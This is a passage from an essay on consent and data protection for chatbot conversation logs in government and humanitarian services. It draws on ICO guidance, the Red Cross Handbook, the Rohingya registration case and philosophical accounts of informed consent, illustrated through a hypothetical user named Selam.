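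Selam is arguably only missing out on something extra. The ICO accepts in *What is valid consent?* that an organisation may keep some benefits for people who consent, as long as it does not unfairly penalise the rest. The app's users did not have Chat before 2026, and all the guidance is still on the website. This argument is reasonable now, but it would weaken if the older channels got worse. Trendall reported that some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day and that the government thinks the chatbot could deal with up to half of the queries. If departments cut staff because of that estimate, people who refused Chat could wait longer.

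An operator should therefore reassess the alternatives as they change. The ICO recommends something similar for "consent or pay", the practice of charging people who refuse personalised advertising. Its *Power imbalance* tells companies to assess whether they hold power over their users, document the result and keep it under review. The ICO's *Consent or pay summary of call for views* mentions public services as a case where people may have little or no choice.

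Telephone lines help people who struggle to read, provided they can speak freely and have time to wait. CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026) reported the government's statement that the chatbot does not replace helplines or the officers who talk to the public. But Selam cannot safely speak aloud in the flat. Contacting a person can also still leave a record, because the Government Digital Service stores its support desk's correspondence in Zendesk, a customer service system.

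### The argument for not asking

If consent is this weak, perhaps an operator should stop asking for it. Review protects every user from wrong answers, and reviewers can miss faults when people refuse. Those who refuse still benefit from corrections made using other people's logs. On this argument, one person should not be able to veto a check that protects everybody, as long as review places little burden on each person.

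Public health offers a precedent for collecting data without consent. In its 2017 guidelines on ethical issues in public health surveillance, the World Health Organization (WHO) holds that people are obliged to contribute when surveillance requires reliable, valid and complete data and suitable protections are in place. It does not consider informed consent ethically necessary in those circumstances. Many countries require doctors to report certain infectious diseases whether or not the patient agrees, because outbreaks can spread from unreported cases.

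This precedent only partly fits chatbot review. Health officials may need to know about every case, but reviewers can do most of their work with a representative sample of users. The WHO's reasoning could justify drawing that sample from everyone without asking, but it gives less support for keeping every conversation for a year. The WHO also says that identifiable surveillance data should not go to agencies likely to use it against individuals. GDS cannot promise Selam that protection, because it will disclose data where the law requires it, including to prevent fraud.

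A second source is the idea of a "learning health care system", in which hospitals study their routine care to improve it. Ruth Faden, who with Tom Beauchamp distinguished real authorisation from valid paperwork, developed the ethics of such a system with Nancy Kass and other colleagues. *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System* (2013) sets out seven obligations. Most fall on clinicians and institutions, which must respect patients' rights, avoid burdening them with non-clinical risks, reduce health inequalities and keep learning. The last falls on patients, who should contribute to the common purpose of improving care because they benefit from what hospitals learned from earlier patients.

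That does not oblige patients to join every study. In a 2014 article, Faden, Beauchamp and Kass argued that some low-risk comparisons of treatments could proceed with simpler consent or none. They limited this to health systems that involve patients in decisions, are open about their research and are accountable for it.

The argument also depends on the institution learning from the conversations it records. An institution that overlooks its errors has little justification for keeping its users' conversations. New York kept records of questions to its MyCity chatbot, but officials overestimated how well it answered them.

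The US regulations on federally supported research offer a more exact test. Under 45 CFR 46.116(f), a review board can waive the consent requirement if a study meets the conditions below. A chatbot operator may never need a waiver, since routine quality checks often fall outside the legal definition of research, but it can still use these conditions to judge whether it would get one.

| Condition for a waiver | How chatbot review compares |
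|---|---|
| The study poses no more than minimal risk | Likely for a question about passport fees; doubtful for Selam's if the log links to an account |
| Researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver | Partly met: volunteers and test questions reveal many faults, but may miss those that affect people who refuse |
| If they use identifiable data, they could not practicably do without it | Rarely met: a reviewer can score an answer without knowing who asked |
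| The waiver will not harm people's rights and welfare | Depends on who else can obtain the log |
| People receive relevant information afterwards, where appropriate | Easily met, for example with a public list of errors found and corrected |

By this test, an operator could make a good case for reading a redacted random sample, but a poor one for letting staff browse conversations linked to accounts. Under the regulation, if researchers ask someone for broad consent to store and reuse identifiable data and the person refuses, the board cannot waive consent for those uses. The ICO similarly considers it misleading and unfair to ask people to choose if the organisation would carry on whatever they answered. Before designing a consent screen, an operator must therefore decide whether it needs everyone's data.

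### Who decides that consent is unnecessary

An obvious objection is that institutions will use this argument to excuse themselves. An operator that wants the data judges its own need for them, estimates the risk to people it will never meet, and describes the result as a public good. The Tuskegee researchers were also seeking knowledge that might help others. US law is more lenient when the state studies its own services. Under 46.116(e), a board can waive consent for certain studies of public benefit programmes without finding that the risk is minimal, when state or local officials run or approve the studies.

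Defenders of the argument can reply that an operator which stops asking must accept other constraints:

- Limits. It reads a sample of a stated size, removes identities first, deletes the text early and keeps it from officials who decide claims. Someone outside the chatbot team checks that it does so.
- Notice. It tells people before their first message that staff may read what they write, and does not disguise this as a question.
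- A right to object. People can use it from within the conversation.

The last of these needs more than a line in a privacy notice. The Department for Business and Trade gives the address of its data protection officer, which is reasonable for exporters. But if Selam had only an address, she would have to write to a stranger and explain why her situation is special, revealing again what she wanted to keep out of the log. A button marked "Don't keep this conversation" would spare her that. The law lets an authority ask for reasons but does not require it to, and it is hard to think of a compelling reason to keep a particular conversation for a routine quality check.

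Such a button restores much of the veto that the argument was meant to remove. If a fifth of users pressed it, the operator would have the same gap in its evidence as if they had refused consent. But under public task, unlike under consent, the conversations of people who do nothing can still enter the sample. That is fair only if the limits protect people who never notice the button.

With all these constraints in place, public task would protect Selam better than the consent GDS now relies on, which comes with 12 months of storage that she can refuse only by not using Chat. Without the constraints, public task would leave her worse off, because she would lose even the opt-in. For a service that people depend on, it is usually sounder to use public task with strict limits for the basic checks, and consent for extras such as a follow-up interview, which people can refuse without losing anything.

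### Ways to make refusal cost less

The surest way to leave people free to refuse is to offer a mode without logs, in which the software deletes each conversation when it ends. The answers must be just as good and just as fast, or the operator is penalising people for refusing. Without the text, the operator cannot investigate a complaint, but software could score each answer for accuracy before deleting the conversation and save only the score, the language and the broad topic. Automated scoring makes mistakes, and the operator would have to tell people that it was being used. Even so, if scores dropped for one language, staff would know to try test questions in it.

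A second option is to store conversations but let nobody read them unless the user complains or gives permission. This suits people who would be embarrassed to have a stranger read their words, and it preserves the evidence if an answer turns out to be wrong. It does little for anyone who fears the state, because a court can order the operator to hand over conversations whether or not anyone has read them, so the operator should not call this option private.

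Operators could also ask for consent after the chatbot answers instead of before. When Selam opens the chatbot, she needs help and does not yet know what she will type. Once she has her answer, she knows what the conversation contains and can refuse without losing anything. The operator has to hold the text until she decides, and needs a rule for people who close the app without choosing, as many will, judging by how few answers New York's users rated. The operator cannot treat silence as consent, because the GDPR requires a clear affirmative act, but treating it as refusal may leave a small and unusual sample. Asking afterwards therefore works best for optional uses, or as a reminder of the right to object.

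An equal human channel is the most expensive option, but for some people it is the only useful one. The channel is equal if people who decline the chatbot get an answer of the same quality, in a language they understand, after a wait they can manage. A phone line that opens at nine and keeps callers on hold for an hour is not equal to a chatbot that answers at midnight. Staff at a library or advice centre could also use the chatbot on someone's behalf and type the question without the personal story. This keeps the person's details out of the log, but they have to trust whoever is typing.

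### Reading a refusal rate near zero

Suppose an operator adds a button for refusing storage and 1 per cent of users press it. It would be tempting to conclude that the other 99 per cent are content. But people can use a choice only if they know about it and believe it is safe. Call the share who do *k*, and the share of those people who refuse *q*. If nobody else refuses, the operator will see a refusal rate of

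*r* = *k* × *q*.

If everyone knows about the choice and trusts it, a refusal rate of 1 per cent means that 1 per cent of people object. If only 4 per cent know about it and trust it, the same rate means that a quarter of them refused. The operator cannot distinguish these cases from the refusal rate alone, so it has to estimate this share, *k*, separately by asking a sample of users whether they could have said no and what they think would have happened if they had.

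Some people refuse by leaving. If 10,000 people reach a consent screen, 9,000 might agree, 10 press "refuse" and 990 close the app. Among those who pressed a button, the refusal rate is 0.1 per cent. If all 990 left because of the screen, the true rate is 10 per cent. Some of them will have lost their connection or been interrupted, so the true rate is between these two figures.

GDS cannot measure a refusal rate among GOV.UK Chat's users, because people must agree before they can use it. Most of the app's registered users had not tried Chat by the official launch. They may not have noticed it, may have had no question to ask, or may have read the third screen and turned back. GDS could measure the size of the last group by counting how many people stop at that screen, without recording who they are.

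The layout of a screen can also produce a low refusal rate. An operator can test this by showing randomly chosen users a version with both buttons the same size and colour and a sentence explaining that refusing does not affect payments. If refusals rise from 1 to 15 per cent, the original figure reflected the old screen more than people's wishes. If they stay at 1 per cent, and users can explain that their payments don't depend on the answer, the operator has fairly good evidence that most people do not mind.

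## Applying humanitarian data rules when consent is not free

A refugee family that needs a tent will probably agree to whatever the registration officer asks, so an aid agency learns little from a refusal rate near zero. According to the Red Cross *Handbook on Data Protection in Humanitarian Action* (third edition, 2024), many aid organisations cannot rely on consent for most of their uses of personal data. They need another legal basis, and they must still inform people and give them a chance to object.

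Now suppose Selam is a refugee and the chatbot she uses is run by an aid agency on WhatsApp. She asks the same question from the same borrowed phone.

### When the Red Cross Handbook rules out consent

The Handbook lists situations in which an agency should choose a basis other than consent. Sometimes staff cannot ask for consent because the person is missing or unconscious, fighting keeps staff away, or staff have to draw up aid lists for huge numbers of people. In other cases staff can ask, but consent means little because people badly need help and have nowhere else to get it. New technology may also send people's data through so many companies and countries that they cannot weigh the risks.

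A WhatsApp chatbot for refugees can easily involve both people in great need and complex technology. Selam's message might pass through Meta, which owns WhatsApp, then a company that hosts the chatbot, then another that supplies the language model. The Handbook also contains a simpler test, under which an agency cannot use consent as its legal basis if it could not help someone who refused.

The other bases are similar to those in European law. An agency may use data to protect someone's vital interests, such as life or safety. That would cover calling for help after Selam writes that her husband hits her, but hardly a reviewer scoring the chatbot's reply three weeks later. Bodies with a mandate in national or international law, such as the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), can rely on the public interest. A charity without such a mandate usually relies on legitimate interests.

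The Handbook requires an agency's use of data to be necessary and not just convenient. But its examples of legitimate interests include making the organisation's work more effective and efficient. Read alone, that example could justify almost any review of a chatbot log.

The agency's remaining duties are therefore important. It should explain how it uses data, through posters, leaflets or group talks if it cannot speak to everyone. It should offer people the chance to object as early as possible, preferably when it collects the data. If someone gives an adequate reason and the agency has no other basis that makes the use necessary, it should stop using that person's data.

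The Handbook argues that, for complex technology, consent leaves the individual to assess the risks, whereas other legal bases require the agency to do more of that assessment. This argument fails if the agency stops relying on consent and does not assess the risks itself.

### What the 2023 and 2025 guidance adds

The Inter-Agency Standing Committee, a forum where UN agencies and other aid organisations agree on common policy, endorsed the Data Responsibility Working Group's *Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action* (2023). The guidance treats consent as one of several equally valid bases for processing data. It also defines sensitive data by the harm that disclosure is likely to cause in a particular place, so even figures without names can be sensitive. A count of questions about violent husbands from one small refugee camp might qualify.

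Under the guidance, an organisation should carry out a data impact assessment, a study of likely harms and benefits, for every activity that involves sensitive data, and should involve the people affected where feasible. If the foreseeable harms still outweigh the benefits after precautions, it should redesign the activity or stop it. It should also keep a register of the data it manages and a log of incidents. The guidance is not a compliance standard, and an organisation's own policies take precedence where the two conflict.

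The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, went further in its January 2025 guidelines, which set a minimum standard for the data it manages and the activities it coordinates. The guidelines implement the 2023 guidance and a policy that the United Nations (2024) adopted for its Secretariat. The policy requires an impact assessment whenever staff handle sensitive data, including migration status, health and personal finances, or use artificial intelligence to process personal data. A benefits chatbot for refugees meets both conditions. The assessors must also consider not processing the data at all.

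The policy is weaker on notice. UN offices should make general information about purposes and safeguards available, except where this would be "contrary to the purpose of data processing". A chatbot operator could hardly use that exception, since quality checks still work when people know about them.

### How agencies run their chatbots

*Chatbots in Humanitarian Contexts* (2023), a study for the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), examines how aid agencies use chatbots. Researchers at The Engine Room, a non-profit organisation, interviewed 11 practitioners and received five replies to a short survey. They did not interview users, and most of the chatbots recognised only keywords, so the study is a better guide to agencies' problems than to refugees' views or current AI.

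Several technologists and data specialists worried that people give implied consent just by starting a conversation. A user accepts WhatsApp's terms when she installs the app, but the agency may tell her nothing about what its own chatbot collects. One survey respondent's organisation had built a separate notice and consent request.

Staff at some agencies already read transcripts to check that people got what they needed and to contact those who did not. This kind of review can help Selam herself. But staff can only call her back if they keep a phone number with her conversation, so the more directly review helps the person, the harder it is to make the log anonymous.

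An agency also cannot predict what a log will contain from the chatbot's purpose. One organisation built a chatbot to counter COVID-19 misinformation and received many requests for food. People used another chatbot to report dangerous situations. Two organisations noticed that people were giving their chatbots more information than necessary, and chose simple menus instead of free text. With a menu, Selam cannot type the story of her marriage, but if she taps a button marked "Violence at home", the record of that tap is sensitive too.

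### What messaging apps add to the exposure

An app can protect the words of a message and still reveal much about the sender. In the Handbook chapter *Mobile messaging apps*, Marelli (2024) explains that metadata, the data about a message, can include the sender's and recipient's phone numbers, the time, the location, the internet address and codes that identify the handset and SIM card. End-to-end encryption, which prevents the app company from reading a message in transit, may not protect any of this metadata. Many app companies say they keep metadata but rarely say for how long.

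Someone with only the metadata might see that a phone in Selam's building contacted a refugee agency four times in one night. Where the law requires people to register SIM cards, the number also leads to a name, which in this case would be her sister-in-law's.

Marelli cites a study of 1.5 million mobile phone users over 15 months, in which knowing roughly where and when a person was on four occasions was enough to single out 95 per cent of them. The study did not examine chatbot messages, but it is a reason not to treat location records as anonymous just because they lack names.

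Encryption does not protect the chatbot's log either. The software has to read Selam's message to answer it, so the agency or its contractor holds a readable copy. Some international organisations have legal immunities that allow them to resist governments' requests for data, but the IFRC study found that these immunities do not apply when the organisations use an outside company's software. A UN agency could refuse to hand over a conversation stored on its own server but be unable to protect the copy on a contractor's server.

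Agencies could choose a safer app, but fewer people might use it. Several organisations in the study knowingly chose apps with weaker protection because the people they wanted to reach already had them. Marelli suggests a compromise in which the agency uses the popular app only to direct people to a more secure one. That would not help Selam much, because it would be impractical for her to install a new app on a phone she has to return in the morning.

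### An impact assessment for a chatbot log

The Handbook's chapter *Data Protection Impact Assessments (DPIAs)* divides an assessment into eleven steps. The agency first decides whether it needs an assessment and how thorough to be. It then appoints a team and gives it a budget and a timetable. The team includes or consults the agency's data protection officer and has members who know the project. For a chatbot, the team could include someone who answers refugees' questions in person and knows what they are likely to type.

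Next the team describes the project and maps the data, recording what the agency collects and why, who can open it, and when the agency deletes it. Selam's conversation might be stored on her sister-in-law's phone, on the chatbot platform, with the company that supplies the language model, and in a reviewer's spreadsheet. Each copy needs its own deletion date. The Handbook suggests retaining data in layers, so an agency might keep the full text for 30 days, then a version without the phone number for another 60, and then delete everything.

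The team consults people inside and outside the agency whom the project may affect, and then lists the risks. In the Handbook's terms, a risk arises only when a threat meets a vulnerability. An agency cannot stop governments from asking for data, but it can have nothing left to hand over. For Selam's chatbot, the list might start like this:

| Threat | Vulnerability | Possible harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
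| A relative opens WhatsApp | The chat stays on a shared phone | Her husband learns that she may leave | An early warning, with instructions for deleting the chat |
| A government demands records | A contractor without immunity holds the text | Officials learn about her household or migration status | Hosting by the agency, or early deletion |
| A reviewer recognises her | The phone number appears beside the text | Gossip reaches her family | Hide the number and choose reviewers from another area |
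| Hackers copy the log | The agency keeps old conversations indefinitely | Strangers publish or sell her story | A fixed deletion date |

Hacking is a realistic threat even for careful organisations. In January 2022, attackers accessed data that the International Committee of the Red Cross, where Marelli works, held on more than half a million people.

For each risk, the team judges how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Likelihood is hard to judge because aid agencies document few incidents. Suppose the agency has run 3,000 conversations and knows of no harm. Even if it would have heard about every case, the arithmetic used earlier for rare faults allows it to be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about one in 1,000. If the service grew to 100,000 conversations, up to 100 people could still be harmed. The Handbook therefore tells agencies to treat a severe harm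 of unknown likelihood as a high risk.

The team must then find ways to reduce the risks. If the agency wants to share figures from the log, it can test them for *k*-anonymity, meaning that every record shares its identifying details with at least *k* − 1 others. Suppose the figures include city, language and time since arrival, and only two Swahili speakers in one city arrived six to nine months ago. For them *k* is 2. Replacing the city with the state might raise it to 40, but staff could no longer tell which city had the problem. The method works only on fixed categories, so it can't protect the sentence in which Selam describes her husband and son.

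In the remaining steps, the team makes recommendations, writes a report and sees that the agency acts on it. A data protection expert checks the work, and the agency updates the assessment if the project changes. Switching to another company's language model would be a good reason for an update, because it sends the conversations somewhere new. The Handbook encourages agencies to consider publishing the report, or a summary if the full version would endanger people.

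### Alma, a chatbot for refugees in the United States

The International Rescue Committee, an aid charity, runs the chatbot Alma on WhatsApp for refugees and other newcomers to the United States. Alma covers benefits, housing, work and documents in English, Dari/Farsi, Spanish and Swahili. The October 2025 version of its *AI for Life Mapping Assistance “Alma” Data and Privacy Policy* shows how an agency can stop relying on consent and still leave much of the remaining work undone.

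The IRC relies on legitimate interests because, it says, it must use personal data to give people information about resources and their rights. That reason justifies answering a question, but keeping the conversation for later review needs a separate justification, which the policy does not contain.

Alma's logs include whatever people type. The IRC uses them to monitor performance and check the quality of answers, and it uses AI to flag harmful content. Authorised staff and approved contractors and vendors can read the logs. The chatbot uses models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. By default these companies do not train on the conversations, but OpenAI may keep data for up to 30 days to look for abuse. The IRC sets no fixed period for keeping its own chat logs.

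The policy contradicts itself on sensitive data. The IRC warns that messages may include information about health, religion, ethnic origin or sexual orientation. Yet the section on rights states that "we do not collect any sensitive personal data" and that the IRC therefore offers no way to limit the use of such data or to consent beforehand. The IRC may mean that it doesn't ask for sensitive data. But if a woman tells Alma about her illness, the IRC has collected sensitive data about her, and she still has neither option.

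The English text is about 3,330 words long. It takes 14 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, a typical pace for a fluent adult, and 22 minutes at 150. The reader also has to make sense of passages on pseudonymous data and "context injection techniques". Hardly anyone looking for a food bank will read all of this before asking the chatbot where it is.

To object to the IRC's use of their data, people have to contact its data team, and the IRC must verify their identity by collecting details such as their name. This seems unnecessary when Alma identifies users only by their WhatsApp number. Users can already turn off reminders and personalisation with a WhatsApp command, and the IRC could let them refuse storage the same way.

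The policy does have strengths. The IRC doesn't present a forced choice as consent, names its AI suppliers, and promises not to sell data.

### The Rohingya registration

The best-known failure of consent in aid work began in 2018, when UNHCR registered Rohingya refugees on behalf of Bangladesh, where they had fled to escape attacks by Myanmar's military. The refugees needed the resulting identity card, the Smart Card, to receive aid. Bangladesh later passed their data to Myanmar to arrange returns.

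Mizzima, a Myanmar news organisation, reported that Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees between September 2020 and March 2021. In Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021), one man recalled a field officer asking whether he agreed to share his data with Myanmar. He felt he could not refuse and still get the card. UNHCR staff told the researchers that they had not discussed any specific risks with refugees before registering them.

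The refugees received a receipt with a ticked box recording their agreement. It was in English, which only three of them could read, according to The Vibes' *UN urged to investigate sharing of Rohingya data* (2021). JURIST's *HRW* (2021) reported that Human Rights Watch also accused UNHCR of not carrying out the full impact assessment its own policies required.

UNHCR denied wrongdoing. It said it had explained why it was collecting the data and had put no Rohingya at risk, according to Biometric Update's *UNHCR shared Rohingya biometric data ‘without consent’*. Its spokesman said the agency had clear policies for safeguarding refugees' data. In other exchanges with Human Rights Watch, it argued that registration helps governments protect refugees and that governments have a right to know who lives on their territory.

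A Human Rights Watch researcher conceded that it was hard to generalise from so few interviews, which cannot show how many of the roughly 880,000 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh had a similar experience. But the staff's own account does not depend on the sample size, and an agency can explain a purpose without explaining the dangers. The interviewees who knew they were on the list for return hid rather than board the buses to Myanmar.

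*The Data of the Most Vulnerable People is the Least Protected*, an Ada Lovelace Institute article, sets out Human Rights Watch's wider view of consent. It argues that consent means nothing when people urgently need help, but that it is still the right standard for data this sensitive. Both claims can hold if agencies respond by collecting much less data. When people cannot freely consent, the Handbook directs an agency to another legal basis, while Human Rights Watch questions whether the agency has any right to the data.

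The legal part of this argument is incomplete. Human Rights Watch notes that the GDPR allows organisations to use sensitive data to protect vital interests only if the person cannot consent, and concludes that consent is the appropriate standard. But the GDPR also allows the use of sensitive data on other grounds, including substantial public interest. The practical part is stronger, because aid workers told the researchers that they lacked the resources for meaningful impact assessments and that UN agencies and donor governments had threatened to cut funding if they refused to collect and share data.

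### Madianou's critique

Even a careful assessment may overlook whom the data serves. In *Nonhuman humanitarianism*, Madianou (2021) argues that humanitarian chatbots reproduce colonial inequalities, because people in richer countries design them, test them on refugees and gain data and publicity from the results. She draws on 45 interviews with aid workers, donors, developers and others between 2016 and 2020, as well as observation at industry events and her own use of the chatbots.

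Her most useful finding for chatbot logs, from earlier research after Typhoon Haiyan, is that agencies set up text-message hotlines to listen to people affected by the storm but used them mainly to produce evidence for audits. Agencies could use chatbot logs the same way. An agency might report 50,000 conversations to its donors without correcting a single wrong answer, and Selam would have taken a risk to improve the agency's statistics.

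Madianou's interview groups did not include refugees, so her evidence on how they experience chatbots is indirect. She also studied systems much less capable than today's, and some of her complaints about poor conversation are now out of date. Her concern about power still applies, because a better language model does not change who decides what happens to the log. But agencies can change course. UNHCR withdrew a chatbot it had developed with Facebook for its Jordan office after a pilot in 2017 and 2018 revealed legal, data protection and other problems.

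### Whether responsibility really shifts to the agency

The Rohingya case partly supports the Handbook's argument for dropping consent. The ticked box recorded refugees' agreement without giving them any control. If UNHCR had ruled out consent from the start, it would have had to defend sharing data with Myanmar as necessary and safe, which would have been much harder.

However, an agency can follow every required step and still decide against the interests of people in its records. The Data Responsibility Working Group gives an invented example in which an armed faction demands lists of aid recipients. The agencies carry out an impact assessment and then share personal data to keep their access to the region and avoid endangering their staff. They tell the recipients and add safeguards, but do not let each person decide whether to be included. This may be the right choice for the population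 as a whole, but it could be disastrous for a family that the faction wants to find, and a free right to refuse would have protected them.

It is also unclear who could hold the agencies to account. Immunity helps a UN agency resist a government that wants its data, but it also keeps refugees from suing the agency for breaking national data protection law. A UN committee reviews decisions on people's requests about their data, but its members are UN staff and it can only make recommendations. A charity without immunity may have to answer to a regulator or a court, depending on the country.

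Responsibility shifts to the agency only if somebody can see its reasoning and make it stop logging. At a minimum, the agency should let people object within the chat, publish a summary of its impact assessment before launch, and give an outsider the power to suspend the log. If it does none of this, dropping consent removes a protection, though often a weak one.

The answer also depends on how the agency uses the conversation. Selam loses little if the agency reviews a redacted sample that it soon deletes without asking for her consent, but her refusal could matter a great deal if it wants to give her conversation to a government. The International Rescue Committee promises to ask permission before sharing Alma's data with organisations other than its suppliers, but makes exceptions for a legal process and "to protect us or others". An agency cannot promise to defeat every legal demand,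 but it can delete Selam's conversation before one arrives.

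## Deciding what a person has to understand

An operator has to decide which facts people must understand, whether it asks for consent or only gives notice. People will not take in everything, since Alma's policy alone takes a fluent reader 14 minutes. Philosophers of research ethics disagree about how much someone must understand for her agreement to count as consent.

Suppose Selam sees a screen that reads "We save your chats to improve the service." She understands the sentence and taps "I agree", assuming that only a computer will ever see what she types. But staff read a sample of conversations each week, and they read hers. In one version, the operator never mentions the staff. In the other, the operator explains in a second sentence that staff may read chats, but Selam is in a hurry and taps before she gets to it.

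### The demanding view and its cost

Faden and Beauchamp argue in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) that real authorisation requires substantial understanding. Selam therefore has to understand the facts about the log that matter to her decision, but not every detail of it.

There are two ways to decide what a person has to understand. Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich, in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (2021), attribute to Faden and Beauchamp the idea that she must understand whatever she would consider relevant to her decision. Other philosophers require her to understand whatever affects her interests. These two standards can require her to understand different things. Selam might care a lot that a man from her own community reads her message, even if he never repeats it. She might never have thought about fraud inquiries, which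 could affect her far more.

Both versions of this demanding view imply that Selam has authorised the saving of her chat but not the reading of it, whether the operator hid the second sentence or she missed it.

Few participants in medical research understand this much. Many patients in clinical trials think their doctors are choosing the best treatment for them, when a fixed protocol or chance determines their treatment. Researchers call this the therapeutic misconception. If consent requires substantial understanding, many trials are going ahead without valid consent and should stop, yet hardly anyone calls for that.

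Even experts who endorse the demanding view hesitate to apply it. Millum and Bromwich describe a panel that agreed on the facts people must understand before giving samples to a biobank, a store of tissue and data for future research. The panel then learned that a third of potential donors still did not understand all of these facts after a second explanation. For several of the facts, over 30 per cent of the panel were unwilling to exclude someone who did not understand that fact. Biobanks are a good comparison for chatbot logs because both hold material that strangers will examine later. But the panel's hesitation is weak evidence against the demanding view, since experts in a field that depends on volunteers have a reason to prefer a lower standard.

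### Requiring less when the risk is low

The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan proposed a lower standard in *The Lancet* in 2003 and again in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* (2007). He argued that people who hold the demanding view mistake an ethical aspiration for a minimum standard. In his view, researchers must disclose the facts and obtain voluntary consent. They should hope that people understand what they hear, but consent isn't automatically invalid when someone doesn't understand.

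He starts from what would be lost if valuable research were stopped. Comprehension is usually required so that people can protect their own interests. If an independent committee has found a trial worth joining for the participant's own benefit alone, he argues, her interests are safe even if she misjudges the risks and benefits, so her consent can be valid.

Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, replied that almost no trial meets this condition. Even a comparison of two standard treatments usually involves extra blood tests or scans, which carry some risk and help only the research. Reading chatbot logs likewise adds a little risk for Selam and mainly helps other people. Sreenivasan's argument could therefore excuse her from understanding how the chatbot finds its answers, but not from knowing that the logs are read.

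Sreenivasan also asked why agreeing without understanding should count for less than refusing without understanding, if the clinical trial is good for the person anyway. Bromwich answers that someone who refuses without understanding may miss a benefit but hasn't been wronged, whereas someone who agrees gives up a right. An operator that can't tell whether people understood the consent screen therefore has a reason to treat them as having refused.

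Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer link understanding to risk more generally. In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011), they treat consent as a transaction that must be fair to both sides. On this model, it would be unfair to researchers if they could never be sure that consent was valid, or if they had to test everyone's comprehension in harmless studies. It would also be unfair to turn away people who want to join a study that is good for them.

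PRIM&R's *From the Director*, a tribute to Wertheimer by the head of an American research ethics association, describes two of Miller and Wertheimer's examples. In the first, a trial compares two standard treatments for depression with similar risks. Some patients wrongly believe that the doctor will pick the better one for them, though the researchers have explained that treatments are assigned at random. Miller and Wertheimer accept these patients' consent. In the second, some patients will get a placebo, and the same misunderstanding invalidates consent because patients do not realise that they may go without treatment.

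A question about passport fees is like the first trial, and Selam's question is like the second. An operator usually asks for consent before the person has typed anything, so it doesn't know which kind of question is coming. It can explain the review to everyone as carefully as it would to someone in Selam's position, or it can ask again when a conversation turns to something dangerous.

The director of PRIM&R doubts that risk should determine how much people need to understand. No matter how safe a study is, people should know that they are taking part in research and that it aims to produce general knowledge rather than to care for them. Similarly, a chatbot user could object to a stranger reading her question about passport fees, even if this could do her no harm.

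### Agreeing to an act without knowing all about it

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill describe consent as a way to waive particular existing obligations, prohibitions and rights for a limited purpose. A patient who agrees to an operation waives the rule against cutting her, but only for that surgeon and that operation. They argue that consent can never be fully specific or explicit, and that making it more specific does not always make it better. Both sides need to communicate intelligibly, accurately and honestly about what is relevant.

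*Consent as a compositional act*, a 2024 paper on research data, applies this idea to storage and reuse. It argues that researchers should work out what people can legitimately expect and tell them where the project will depart from it. Selam expects a public body to keep its records secure, so nobody needs to explain encryption to her. When she agrees to let the operator save her chat, she waives any expectation that it will be deleted, but not the expectation that no stranger will read it.

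It is debatable whether a chatbot user is entitled to expect that no clerk will read her messages. A chatbot answers within seconds, even at midnight, which gives people good reason to think that no clerk is involved. An operator could still claim that messaging a government chatbot is no different from writing to a benefits office, where people know that a clerk will open the letter.

Millum and Bromwich separate what the operator must disclose from what the person must understand. They imagine a drug trial in which a researcher tells a volunteer about two risks and warns that there may be others nobody knows about. The volunteer's consent is valid if the researcher knows of no other risks, but not if she knows of a third and doesn't mention it. The volunteer understands the same facts in both cases, so the problem must be that the researcher took control of his decision by withholding the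 third risk.

A person asking someone for consent must tell him what she knows if she has reason to think it relevant to his decision and judges that he would reasonably expect to hear it. She must also put it in a form he can follow, because explaining the risks in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish is no better than hiding them.

The person giving consent has to understand only three things: that they are being asked for it, how to give or refuse it, and what they are agreeing to. They can agree to an act without knowing its risks or purpose, much as people lend a car without asking where the driver is going. But they have to know what the act includes. A patient who lets a nurse "draw blood" has agreed to a needle in the arm and a small sample, so the nurse would not have permission to take two pints.

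Researchers have obligations beyond obtaining valid consent. Millum and Bromwich describe a man who gazes out of the window while a doctor explains an experimental brain implant. He may know enough to consent, since he realises that surgeons will open his skull. The doctor should still check that he understands the risks, because a bad decision could seriously harm him.

### The saved chat on each view

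If the operator never tells Selam that its staff may read her conversation, her consent to their reading it is invalid on all five views. On Millum and Bromwich's account, her consent to the conversation being saved may also be invalid, because the operator withheld a fact that could have made her refuse. The views disagree about cases where the operator does mention the staff but the user misses it.

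| View | A question about passport fees | Selam's question |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial understanding (Faden and Beauchamp) | Valid only if the user would not care who reads it | Invalid, because she missed a fact that matters to her |
| Comprehension as an aim (Sreenivasan) | Doubtful, because the reading does not benefit the user | Invalid, because the reading adds risk without benefiting her |
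| Fair transaction (Miller and Wertheimer) | Valid, because the risk is low and the operator explained clearly | Invalid, because she could be badly harmed |
| Waiver (Manson and O'Neill) | Probably invalid, because the message did not get across | Probably invalid, for the same reason |
| Narrow understanding (Millum and Bromwich) | Invalid if reading is a separate act from saving | Invalid if reading is a separate act from saving |

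The last row depends on how we describe what the user agreed to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people always consent to an act under a certain description. An operator could argue that "to improve the service" implies that somebody will look at the chats, so reading them is a purpose of saving them rather than a separate act. Some users would infer that. But someone who leaves a diary with a friend for safekeeping has not invited the friend to read it, and on people's own phones, "save" usually means that they can find something again.

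An operator may also be innocently mistaken in thinking that a person's consent is valid. Millum and Bromwich accept that a doctor may go ahead if a patient misheard her and she has no reason to suspect it, although his consent is invalid. But an operator whose own figures show that most people tap to agree within two seconds does have reason to suspect that they haven't understood.

### Solove's argument against relying on consent

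Each view so far assumes that a person can give one request her attention. Daniel Solove, an American law professor, thinks this is unrealistic. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), he criticised laws that give people rights over their data and then leave them to weigh the harms and benefits of each use. The harms build up across many decisions, so people cannot judge them one at a time. A benefits chatbot, a housing form and a school application might each hold a harmless detail about Selam. Together, these details could show that she is about to leave her husband and where she is going.

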